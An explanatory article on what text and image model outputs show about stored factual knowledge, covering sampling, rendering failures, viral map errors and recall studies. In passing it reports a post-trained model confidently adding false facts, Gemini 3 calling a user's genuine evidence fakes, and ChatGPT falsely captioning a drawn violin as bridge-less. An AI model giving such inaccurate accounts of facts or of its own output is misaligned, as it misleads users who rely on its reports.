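# What the outputs of text and image models reveal about their knowledge of facts, dates and places

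## How a model comes to answer a factual question

Text models, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Image generators produce a picture from a written request, either alone or as part of a chatbot. People ask both for facts, such as the name of a capital, the list of American presidents or the position of a city on a map. The same words or the same map can come about in several different ways, some of which need no stored fact, so the result is not a sure sign of what the system knows.

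The question "What is the capital of Australia?" is simple enough to follow from start to finish. The answer is Canberra. The most common wrong answer is Sydney, which is larger and better known abroad.

### From the prompt to a word

The chatbot's software first puts any text supplied by the operator before the question, then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the next steps. The model replaces each token's number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token's meaning. The many layers of a neural network then recompute these lists based on the surrounding words. The intermediate numbers are the model's internal states. The network finally produces a probability for every token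 in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

A fact in the answer has to come from the weights, which are the numbers set during training, or from text already in the context, because no step in this loop involves looking up a capital in a table.

Researchers partly understand how a model's internal states settle on one answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined questions whose answer depends on a date, in four models with downloadable weights. A question about Australia's capital would qualify, because its parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927. Along one route, the date changes the internal states at the last token of the subject's name, and parts of the network sensitive to the relation (here, "capital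 of") read the answer from those states. Along a parallel route, the date acts directly on the position where the model predicts the next token, and later computation turns it into a preference for the answer that fits the year. For most questions, both routes contributed to the answer, and their contributions added up. So a fact in a model is more like a preference computed partly from the question's wording than an entry in a list.

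Researchers can also examine a model's internal states with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's representations without further training the model (Iyyer, 2024, *Probing / interpretability*). If the probe can tell true statements from false ones, or northern cities from southern ones, on examples outside its training set, the states contain that information, whether or not the model uses it when it answers.

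Now for the choice of token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.62, Sydney 0.33 and Melbourne 0.05, and treat each name as a single token. The usual method is sampling: the software draws a random number and picks a token in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, written $T$, sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the formula

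$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{u_w/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{u_{w'}/T}}$$

where $u_w$ is the network's raw score for token $w$. This amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is 1. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the probabilities are squared, giving 0.3844, 0.1089 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their sum, 0.4958, gives the second row below.

| Rule for picking the token | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
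|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 62% | 33% | 5% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 78% | 22% | 0.5% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9, temperature 1 | 65% | 35% | never |
| Always the likeliest token | 100% | never | never |

Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Canberra and Sydney together reach 0.95, so it excludes Melbourne.

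All four rows come from the same model with the same weights. At temperature 1, one user in three would see "Sydney" and might post it as proof that the model doesn't know the answer. Under the last rule, every user would see "Canberra", and nobody would learn that "Sydney" had a third of the probability. Repeating the question helps, but the share of each answer estimates the model's own probabilities only at temperature 1 and with no tokens excluded from sampling.

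The draw also affects later tokens, because each token becomes part of the text that the next prediction depends on. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) gives an example using this same question. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, replied that the capital is Canberra and stopped. A version with further training began with the same correct sentence but then falsely added that Canberra was the country's largest city, lay on the northern coast and had over three million people.

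Many current models write intermediate text, which developers call thinking, before the final answer. It usually helps with hard problems, but it also adds context that can lead the model to a wrong answer on an easy question. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), direct answers to a question about the capital of Greece gave Athens. A thinking trace for the same question mentioned Athens as the capital, then raised other cities as possibilities and ended on Thessaloniki. Anyone who saw only the last line would conclude that the model lacked a fact it had written a few lines earlier.

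### What training contributes

Training has two broad phases. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each miss to make the right token more likely. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate what this can teach with sentences whose last word is missing. Filling in "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" teaches the model a fact about Virginia Woolf, while filling in "The professor said that" teaches it to link professors with men if the next word is usually "he". The procedure is the same in both cases and does not distinguish knowledge from a mere pattern in the data. Sydney's 0.33 could likewise come from the many texts that mention Sydney and Australia together.

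Pre-training produces a base model, which continues the text it is given and does not always answer it. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", an early GPT model produced "The small dog crossed the road", which is poor evidence of how well the model could translate into French.

Post-training trains the base model to respond to requests. Developers use example instructions with suitable responses, then pairs of responses of which people or other models preferred one, and then, for reasoning, problems with checkable answers. This mostly shapes how the model uses what it learned in pre-training, though it can also add or distort facts. Jurafsky and Martin print a preference example in which the preferred response contains the false claim that American food labelling counts every processed food in a bottle as a "smoothie". In another example, about malaria, the rejected response is an admission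 of not knowing. Training on examples like these could make a model more likely to give an answer, whether or not its weights hold a good one.

A model's answer can also depend on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. The cutoff hardly matters for the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, but it may decide which prime minister the model names. Image generators have cutoffs too, and heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* gives December 2025 as the cutoff for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which was released in April 2026. Correcting a model in a chat doesn't move its cutoff, because the correction changes the context but not the weights.

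### Text the user does not see

Operators usually add a system prompt silently before the user's words to set the model's role and tone. It can be thousands of tokens long, as it is for Anthropic's Claude. If the system prompt includes today's date, the model can state the year correctly even if its weights point to an earlier one. An old date in the prompt can also lead the model to state the wrong year.

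Search works in a similar way. The model produces a command, such as a search for "capital of Australia", other software runs it, and the results go into the context, where the model can use them in its next predictions. If the model then replies "Canberra", this shows that it can pick an answer out of a page, but its weights might still favour Sydney. To measure parametric knowledge, which is what the model can supply from its weights alone, an experimenter has to switch search off and control everything else in the prompt. Someone reading a screenshot can rarely tell whether search was off or what else was in the prompt.

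### How a chatbot makes a picture

When a user asks a chatbot for a picture, it may pass the request to a separate image generator. A unified multimodal model, which reads and produces both text and images, may instead draw the picture itself. In the handover described in OpenAI's developer guide, the chat model calls an image model as a tool and automatically rewrites the request. In the guide's example, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewritten request puts the scarf on the otter, although the original didn't specify which animal wore it, and adds a heartwarming style that the user hadn't mentioned.

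The rewriting could matter much more for a map of Australia. If the user asks for "the capital" and the chat model writes "Canberra" into the new prompt, the image generator only has to draw the word and place it. If the chat model leaves the phrase unchanged, the generator must supply the city itself. Developers can inspect the rewritten prompt, but it does not appear in the picture. The fact could also come from a web search, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that the system's thinking mode can search the web before it draws.

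Unified models are supposed to shorten this path. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) stated that the image generation built into GPT-4o "can use everything it knows" in making pictures. In *GIR-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave BAGEL, an open unified model, an indirect description of the phrase "I Have a Dream". BAGEL's reasoning text identified the phrase correctly, but the picture lacked it. When they took the expanded prompt from the reasoning and fed it back in, the words appeared. BAGEL could therefore identify the phrase and draw it, but had failed to carry it from its reasoning into the picture. Li and colleagues suggest that in many unified models a narrow connection between the language part and the drawing part loses detail, though one example with BAGEL cannot establish that cause.

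Lettering is especially difficult because, as *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) points out, a single wrong letter spoils a word, while a tree can be slightly wrong and still be a tree. Some errors may arise before drawing starts. *TextPecker* (2026) reports a common explanation that the spelling degrades when the system encodes the prompt. Other errors arise at the end, in models that draw by predicting image tokens, each standing for a small patch of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. *Residual Decoder Adapter* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this coding loses fine strokes. Improving only the decoding, with the model that predicts the tokens left unchanged, raised the share of text that a reading program recognised correctly on one test from 24.52% to 58.26%. That gain cannot have come from new knowledge. However, that version of the model was already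 specialised in text, and general-purpose models mostly improved by only a point or two, so decoding is only part of the problem.

The cleanest way to test an image model's lettering separately from its knowledge is to give it the words to copy. In *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, Hong and Zhou (2026) gave image generators passages of 64 to 512 words from Wikipedia to copy onto a plain white page. The best generator, GPT-Image-2, got 4.9% of characters and 28.3% of words wrong, while the text model GPT-5.2, copying in text, had an error rate of 0.24%. If letters failed independently at 4.9%, the eight letters of "Canberra" would contain a mistake about a third of the time, even with the right answer in the prompt. A short label on an uncrowded map should have fewer errors per letter than a long page. On multiple-choice questions in grade-school science, the two models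 scored nearly the same, with 96.5% correct for GPT-Image-2 and 98.8% for GPT-5.2.

Maps are hard for image models because most of the words on them are small. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) found that errors were concentrated in small secondary text such as street signs. This is how GPT-5 could type a perfect list of the American states but also produce a map with "Onegon" on it, as Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* recorded in August 2025. Newer systems render text far better, but OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* still advises users to spell unusual names letter by letter and to check the labels and facts in diagrams. It also describes separate settings for planning the picture and for visual detail, and suggests raising the detail setting when the layout is right but the small text is wrong.

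### Rival explanations of an output

Any reply to the question about Australia, typed or drawn, could have one or more of these explanations behind it.

| Explanation | What produces the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge | The weights supply the fact, with no search or document in the prompt | "Canberra", under many phrasings |
| Association | A statistical link in the training data, which may or may not match the truth | "Sydney", a name that often occurs near "Australia" |
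| Prompt effect | Wording, context or instructions, apart from the fact in question | "Sydney", after the user has called it the capital |
| Retrieved text | A search result or other document in the context | "Canberra", from a web page |
| Rendering failure | The system could write the answer, but the drawing spoils it | "Canbrera", on a map |

Knowledge and association are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both are stored in the weights and an association often gives the right answer. The answer "Canberra" alone is consistent with every row of the table except the last. A map that marks Sydney as the capital might result from an association in the image generator, a leading request, or a chat model that wrote the wrong city into the prompt. Sampling adds random variation in every case.

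Evaluators can separate these influences on an answer by changing one condition at a time. Switching search off removes retrieved text. Rephrasing the question shows whether its wording affects the answer. If the model is given the exact labels for a map, any remaining errors come from the drawing.

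## Viral screenshots and published mistakes as evidence

Most mistakes that become famous come without such controls. Someone posts a single map or conversation, often without the full prompt, and readers draw conclusions about what the model knows. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 received wide coverage, and some support much firmer conclusions than others.

### GPT-5's maps and presidents

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert in any subject. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine* noted that users were soon posting maps of the United States and Australia with absurd labels. The Register, a technology news site, then tried the prompt "generate a map of the USA with each state named". The states had the right shapes and sizes, but only Montana and Kansas were named correctly. Oregon became "Onegon",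 Oklahoma "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota "Ternia". GPT-5 did better with South America, where it labelled the five largest countries correctly but called Ecuador "Felizio" and Uruguay "Urigim", according to Briefly's *GPT-5 makes up presidents, states when asked to draw*, a summary of The Register's article.

The Register also asked for a drawn timeline that named every American president. The picture showed only 26, although 45 men had held the office. It dated the third president to 1931 and listed a "Willian H. Brusen" as president in 1991.

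Many people treated these pictures as direct evidence of the model's knowledge. Quartz wrote that users had been promised PhD-level intelligence and got a model that "thinks Oregon is called 'Onegon'".

The best evidence against that reading comes from Mark Liberman, who gave GPT-5 the same map prompt and reported the result on the linguistics blog Language Log. The map was somewhat better, but Florida was labeled "FEORDA" and West Virginia "NESK AMENSI". GPT-5 also gave Liberman a typed list of the states, and every name, capital and area in it was correct, so the fault lay somewhere in turning the names into a picture. One commenter, Gregory Kusnick, suggested that the system was producing pixels that looked like map text, without treating the labels as language.

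The evidence on the presidents is weaker, because Liberman's post has no typed list of them, only eight drawings of the timeline from one conversation. After the first drawing, GPT-5 wrote that the timeline contained "incorrect and fictional names" and offered to try again. "EDWARD WIERDL", the next-to-last president in the first drawing, was missing from the second. A stored false belief would presumably be more stable. Still, bad lettering can't explain why The Register's timeline left out so many presidents. Perhaps the chat model passed on the request without a list of names, leaving the image generator to supply them, or perhaps the generator ran out of room. The Register's account doesn't include the rewritten prompt, which might have shown why.

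Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* describes an exchange a few weeks later in which Liberman got both kinds of output. GPT-5 had drawn a stack of books by "Jonis Joyce" and "Tohi Morrison". When Liberman complained, it typed the names James Joyce and Toni Morrison correctly while explaining what had gone wrong. The next picture had "SMAKESPEARE" on a spine. The one after that was correct, though Liberman had asked only for a woman in place of the man.

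### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. When he told the model that the date was 17 November 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it. BusinessGhana reports that he then supplied news articles, images and search results, which the model called AI-generated fakes, listing supposed "dead giveaways". The model's pre-training data ended in 2024, and Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 accepted the date, apologised and expressed amazement at the news.

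Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* concluded that text models cannot perceive reality and depend on their training data and tools. That explains why the weights held nothing about 2025, but not why Gemini 3 refused to accept the correct date, which was in the conversation from early on. The model failed to use information it had been given.

A system prompt may have encouraged the model's suspicion, as one user suggested to Karpathy, or post-training may have taught it to resist users who assert odd things. The model apparently rejected search results that Karpathy pasted in but accepted those the tool fetched, so their source may have mattered. But the tool also brought in more material, and did so later in the conversation, and we can't separate these influences using a single conversation.

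Search did not completely fix the problem either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) is a user's account of the model's behaviour three months later, with search on and the date in the prompt. The user found the final answers nearly always reasonable. Asked who led the Department of War, Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its thinking, however, it had described the news reports from 2026 as suggesting satire or an alternate reality, and for other questions it concluded that someone was testing it. A screenshot of the answer alone would not have shown this reasoning. Systematic tests are needed to determine how common the habit is among models.

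### The State Department and Kentucky maps

On 30 July 2026, the US State Department showed a map of Africa at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro. Every country marked on the map was in the wrong place. Nigeria was landlocked in the Sahara, Mozambique was in the Horn of Africa, and Ivory Coast was on the wrong side of the continent. Reuters found a watermark indicating that OpenAI's tools had made the image, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*. The department took responsibility and said a team member had hastily changed the slides.

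Some people drew conclusions about the staff. Matt Petit of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, wrote that whoever made and approved the slide did not know where African countries are. Liberman, however, wrote in Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) that AI systems "still can't label diagrams".

This failure differs from GPT-5's because the reports mention no misspelled countries, only names in the wrong places. A commenter on Liberman's post compared the coloured shapes with an atlas and concluded that they were drainage basins. The shape labelled Nigeria roughly matched the area that drains into Lake Chad, and a white streak through "Cote d'Ivoire" looked like Lake Malawi. If so, the map showed no countries, and geographical knowledge could not have put the names on the right shapes. Another commenter noticed that the colour for Ivory Coast was in the right spot and only the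 connecting line was wrong. Liberman thought that the OpenAI program had probably picked the base map, but the prompt isn't public, and the team member might have uploaded the map.

Even less is known about the map in a planner that Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, gave students in August 2026. The map labelled Kentucky "Venecky" and Illinois "Vitoiis", and the planner also showed a solar system with a planet called "Marc". Schanie reported in *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* that parents suspected AI, and in *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* that the school had designed the planner itself. Neither the tool used nor the date of the images has been made public.

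Novak (2026), in *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use*, tried to reproduce the map on 18 August for the news site Gizmodo. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all drew accurate maps of the United States, Claude with abbreviations for the state names. Google's Gemini produced gibberish, including a state called "Nontana" next to Montana. Gemini may therefore have drawn the planner's map, but Novak also allowed for an image generator from a year or so earlier, when such errors were more common, or an obscure product sold to schools. The article's main criticism was of the adults who had handed out the planner without checking it. The planner is almost worthless as evidence about any particular model's knowledge, because nobody knows which model drew the map and so which one to ask for a typed list of states.

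### Gary Marcus's labelled diagrams

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, has argued for years that errors like these involve more than spelling. His favourite test is a bicycle with labelled parts. He makes the argument most clearly in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, which discusses a picture that another user had offered as a success. Its labels were real words, but the one for the rear brake pointed at the big rear gear, and the brake itself was labelled with the name of a part of the frame. Marcus thought the system had put the brake label where modern disc brakes usually sit, even though the bicycle in the drawing had an older kind of brake, whereas someone who understood what a brake does would look for the part that stops the wheel.

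This is a better argument than the one from "Onegon", because poor lettering can't explain a legible label on the wrong part. A typed list of state names doesn't rebut it either. To rebut it, the same system would have to explain in text what a rear brake does, where it sits on each kind of bicycle and which part of a photograph it is. Marcus doesn't report asking these questions, so the diagram could have come from a text model that understands brakes and an image generator that places labels by association.

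Marcus had faced a version of this objection in August 2025, when GPT-5 also failed the parts test and some readers pointed out that an older image model was doing the drawing. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, answered that this was a poor excuse for a product billed as "fully multimodal". That is a fair complaint about the product, since a system that can name the parts of a bicycle but can't use the names in a drawing has a defect. The complaint doesn't settle whether the facts are in the weights. The same post says that GPT-5 answered several typed questions correctly and failed only with images.

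Asking a model to label an existing picture tests its labelling separately from its drawing. The economist Gary Smith had asked GPT-5 to draw a possum with five labelled body parts, and the nose label pointed to a leg and the tail label to a foot. Mind Matters (2025) reports that when Smith repeated the test, he accidentally asked for a "posse" and got a picture of one. Liberman found similar labelling errors when GPT-5 drew a cat and a human hand. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) reports that GPT-5 "did OK" when he uploaded an existing image, though one reader objected that a "hand" label still pointed at empty space. This suggests that GPT-5's problem is with labelling its own drawings, but the evidence is a single image with a disputed label.

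In the most careful tests of this kind, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) gave ChatGPT 17 fixed prompts in November 2024, mostly for objects with unusual parts. They allowed three tries at each and explained the fault after every miss. ChatGPT never got 13 of them right. When asked for a violin with no bridge, it drew a violin with a bridge and wrote above the image that it had drawn one without. Marcus and Davis thought the text correctly reflected the request and blamed the image generator. But ChatGPT could have written that caption by repeating the prompt, without knowing anything about violins, and the caption was false. Marcus and Davis warned that it is dangerous to describe an AI system's errors in human terms, especially from so few examples.

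Eight months later, Davis (2025) reran the same prompts in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. Davis now counted 11 earlier failures instead of 13 and found that only four of them remained. The violin now had no bridge and the rabbit had four ears, as requested, and the label on the ladder was correct. The chat model was called ChatGPT-4o in both rounds, but in between OpenAI had replaced the separate image generator, DALL-E 3, with one built into GPT-4o. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the change of image generator, which would mean that many of the earlier failures had little to do with the text model's knowledge. One remaining error was a bicycle chain that didn't form a loop, and Davis wrote that the AI apparently had "no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic".

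Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander have long argued over improvement of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which Marcus lists failures, a bigger model overcomes them and critics find new ones. Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that a few minutes with GPT-4o had turned up new errors with parts and labels. Both accounts can be right. A later success shows that the obstacle wasn't permanent, but it is weak evidence about whether the earlier model lacked the knowledge or only the ability to draw it.

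### How much a wrong map should count

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that a model that knows the state names still draws a wrong map 50% of the time because of the lettering, and a model that doesn't know them draws a wrong map 95% of the time. A wrong map is then 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times as likely if the model doesn't know the names. For a typed list, suppose the error rates are 2% for a model that knows the names and 90% for one that doesn't. A wrong list is then 0.9/0.02 = 45 times as likely if the model doesn't know the names.

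Bayes' rule turns these likelihood ratios into conclusions:

$$\text{odds of ignorance after} = \text{odds of ignorance before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{ignorant})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{knows})}$$

If someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model doesn't know the names, their odds are 1 to 9. A wrong map multiplies those odds by 1.9, which raises the probability to about 17%.

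| Result | Probability if the model knows | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio | Suspicion of ignorance, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong map | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 17% |
| Wrong typed list | 0.02 | 0.90 | 45 | 83% |
| Correct map | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Correct typed list | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1% |

On these numbers, a correct map is about as good a sign of knowledge as a correct typed list, provided the names weren't in the prompt or a search result. Drawings are poor evidence mainly when they are wrong. GPT-5 produced a wrong map and a correct list. If the two results are independent given what the model knows, the probability that it doesn't know the names falls from 10% to about 2%.

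If one system draws eight wrong timelines, the other seven add little to the evidence from the first, because a system whose lettering reliably fails will spoil all eight whatever it knows. Multiplying by 1.9 for every bad picture would therefore be a mistake, and the resulting ratio of about 170 would overstate the evidence.

The ratio also depends on the image generator. If a newer one gets only 5% of maps wrong when it knows the names, a wrong map has a ratio of 19 and raises the probability that the generator doesn't know the names from 10% to 68%. When the generator is unknown, as in the Kentucky case, the same picture could be anywhere from very weak to fairly strong evidence.

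### Which failures people get to see

The calculation so far assumes that someone asked once and reported the result, but on social media many people ask and few post the successes. If 10,000 people ask for a map and the system fails 1% of the time (again an invented rate), there will be about 100 bad maps to share, and hardly anyone will post the other 9,900. At a failure rate of 50%, there would be about 5,000 bad maps. Some bad maps appear at either rate, so a viral one is almost no evidence of which rate is true.

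Running the same prompt again is far more informative. The new attempt fails with probability 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a failure is 50 times as likely in the second case. Liberman's second bad map was therefore better evidence than another screenshot from someone else's feed. Even reruns can suffer from selection if journalists write only about the ones that fail. Novak avoided this by reporting three successes along with the failure.

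Selection works in the other direction too, since companies choose which pictures to put in a launch.

A single genuine case can prove that a particular system can fail under particular conditions. That is enough to refute a claim that the system never makes such errors, and to justify a school or government department checking its slides. Conclusions about how often the system fails, or why, require a record of the model version, the full prompt, whether search was on and the number of attempts.

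| Case | Model version | Prompt | Search | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 state map | GPT-5, image generator not named | Published | Not stated | One by The Register, one by Liberman |
| Gemini 3 and the date | Gemini 3, before release | Described in outline | Off, then on | One conversation |
| State Department map | An OpenAI tool | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kentucky map | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
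| Davis's rerun | ChatGPT-4o | Published | Not stated | Up to three per prompt |

In another case from August 2025, OpenAI's small downloadable model gpt-oss-20b gave The Register the wrong winner of the 2024 election, Joe Biden. Briefly's *OpenAI's open LLMs can't believe that Trump is president* adds that other tries produced refusals or warnings that the election fell after the model's knowledge cutoff, and that the larger 120B version didn't repeat the error. A screenshot would have given a different impression of what OpenAI's models knew depending on which model and which try it showed.

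Successes need counting as well. One accurate map from ChatGPT in August 2026 doesn't show that it is reliable, because a system that fails 30% of the time would also draw an accurate map on most tries. Even 30 correct maps in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

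## Whether a fact is stored and whether it can be recalled

A wrong typed list is much better evidence of ignorance than a wrong map, but "ignorance" can mean either that the fact is missing from the model's weights or that it is stored there and the model fails to recall it when asked in a particular way. For example, a chatbot might fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. We can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the training data contained too little about the club or the model stored the fact but didn't recall it in response to this question.

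Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a model that stored facts but could not recall them when prompted in an unfamiliar format. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of invented countries. One copy's training data gave these facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other's also included questions, short dialogues and other formats. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. Afterwards, each completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When prompted with the list entry "- Capital of X:", a format absent from both copies' training, the copy trained only on statements produced the right capital 0.0% of the time, and the other copy did so 97.7% of the time.

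The first copy had learned the capitals but couldn't recall them in list entries, so a test that used only list entries would have wrongly suggested that it had never learned them. Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help. But when Jang and colleagues replaced the internal state just before the answer with the one that the statement form produces, accuracy on list entries rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. This is an extreme case, because the model was trained on each new fact in only one wording, and real facts usually appear in many.

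### The WikiProfile test

An experiment like this requires control over a model's training, which outsiders don't have for a commercial chatbot. Some researchers instead look for hidden knowledge, meaning correct information that they can read better from a model's internal states than from any of its answers, but this requires access to the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) devised a test that uses only questions and answers in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. An empty shelf stands for a fact that the model doesn't hold, and a lost key stands for a fact that it holds but can't produce.

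The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably include in training data. Each fact links two things in the order the article mentions them. If the article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the direct question is where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

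Every fact comes with ten questions. Two of them include the article's text up to the point where the answer would come. In one, the model has to continue the text. For example, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money lists three founding members and breaks off at "along with bassist", and the correct continuation is Bobby Paterson. In the other, the same passage is followed by a question. Four more questions, two direct and two reverse, come without the passage. In each pair, one question is worded closely to the article and the other is more conversational. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of those four.

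Calderon and colleagues put all ten to 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected eight responses each time at temperature 1, about 4.5 million in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. The grade of a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and non-answers count as neither. That is a sensible precaution, because *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found that most recall failures in models with further training were mismatches of format or length, with no clearly wrong name in them.

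A model encodes a fact $f$ if it passes at least one of the two tasks with restored context, $\mathcal{E}_f$. It knows the fact if it passes all four of the questions without context or answer options, $Q_f$:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

If all eight responses are gradable, passing requires at least five correct ones. Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding with the model's thinking turned off, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. They tested knowing both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles.

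| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking | With Oasis and the Boardwalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | The model can't name the club even when given the start of the article |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | It completes the article correctly but fails at least one of the four questions, even after thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | It passes all four only after writing about, say, the band's early days in Manchester |
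| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | It passes all four at once |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | It can't complete the article, but reasons that a Manchester band probably started at a well-known Manchester club |

### What the 13 models could recall

In the latest version of the paper, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about 34%. The table gives the full profiles for five of the models, as percentages of facts.

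| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and the figure after the name is the number of weights in billions. The smallest mostly lacks the facts. The largest encodes about three quarters of them, but recall failures are its most common kind of error. So when a small model gives a wrong answer about something in Wikipedia, it probably lacks the fact, while GPT-5 probably has the fact stored even when it answers wrongly.

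The two definitions create part of this gap, since a fact needs one pass out of two to count as encoded and four out of four to count as known. A model that passed each question independently with probability 0.9 would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts and know only $0.9^4 = 66\%$, even though all the questions were equally hard. A real model's answers about one fact tend to be right or wrong together, so the true effect must be smaller. A fairer comparison uses only the two direct questions, which have the same answer as the tasks with context. GPT-5 passed both for 82.9% of the facts it encoded. The remaining 17% is a substantial gap, but about half the headline figure.

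Recall failed more often for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth, using page views as a rough proxy for how often a fact appears in training data. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The largest models seem to store many of the obscure facts they get wrong, although earlier researchers had mostly attributed such mistakes to a lack of capacity.

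Reversing the question also lowered accuracy. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it encoded, 9 percentage points less than for the direct questions. Rewording a question without reversing it made no statistically significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, although wording matters a great deal in some other tests.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) documented the trouble with reversed questions in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. For facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 supplied the name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but supplied the description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts with the name first, it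 was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. Those reverse tests showed no sign of even a weak link, since the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her son. Across 1,000 celebrities, it identified parents 79% of the time, but when asked about those parents, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. Base models from the Llama-1 family, which had no such post-training, were also better at identifying the parents than the celebrity child.

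Calderon and colleagues argue that a model trained on "A is B" also learns "B is A" but has trouble producing the answer unaided, whereas many readers took the result to mean that it doesn't learn "B is A". When the models chose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. In the researchers' view, a model that can pick out Oasis must have the link between the club and the band.

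This argument has a gap, because once "Oasis" is among the options, the model no longer has to get from the club to the band. It can start from each band and check where that band first played, which is the direction it learned. WikiProfile's encoding tasks don't test the club-to-band direction either, because the answer to both is what the article mentions second (here, the club). A fact can therefore count as encoded even if the weights give the model no way to get from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

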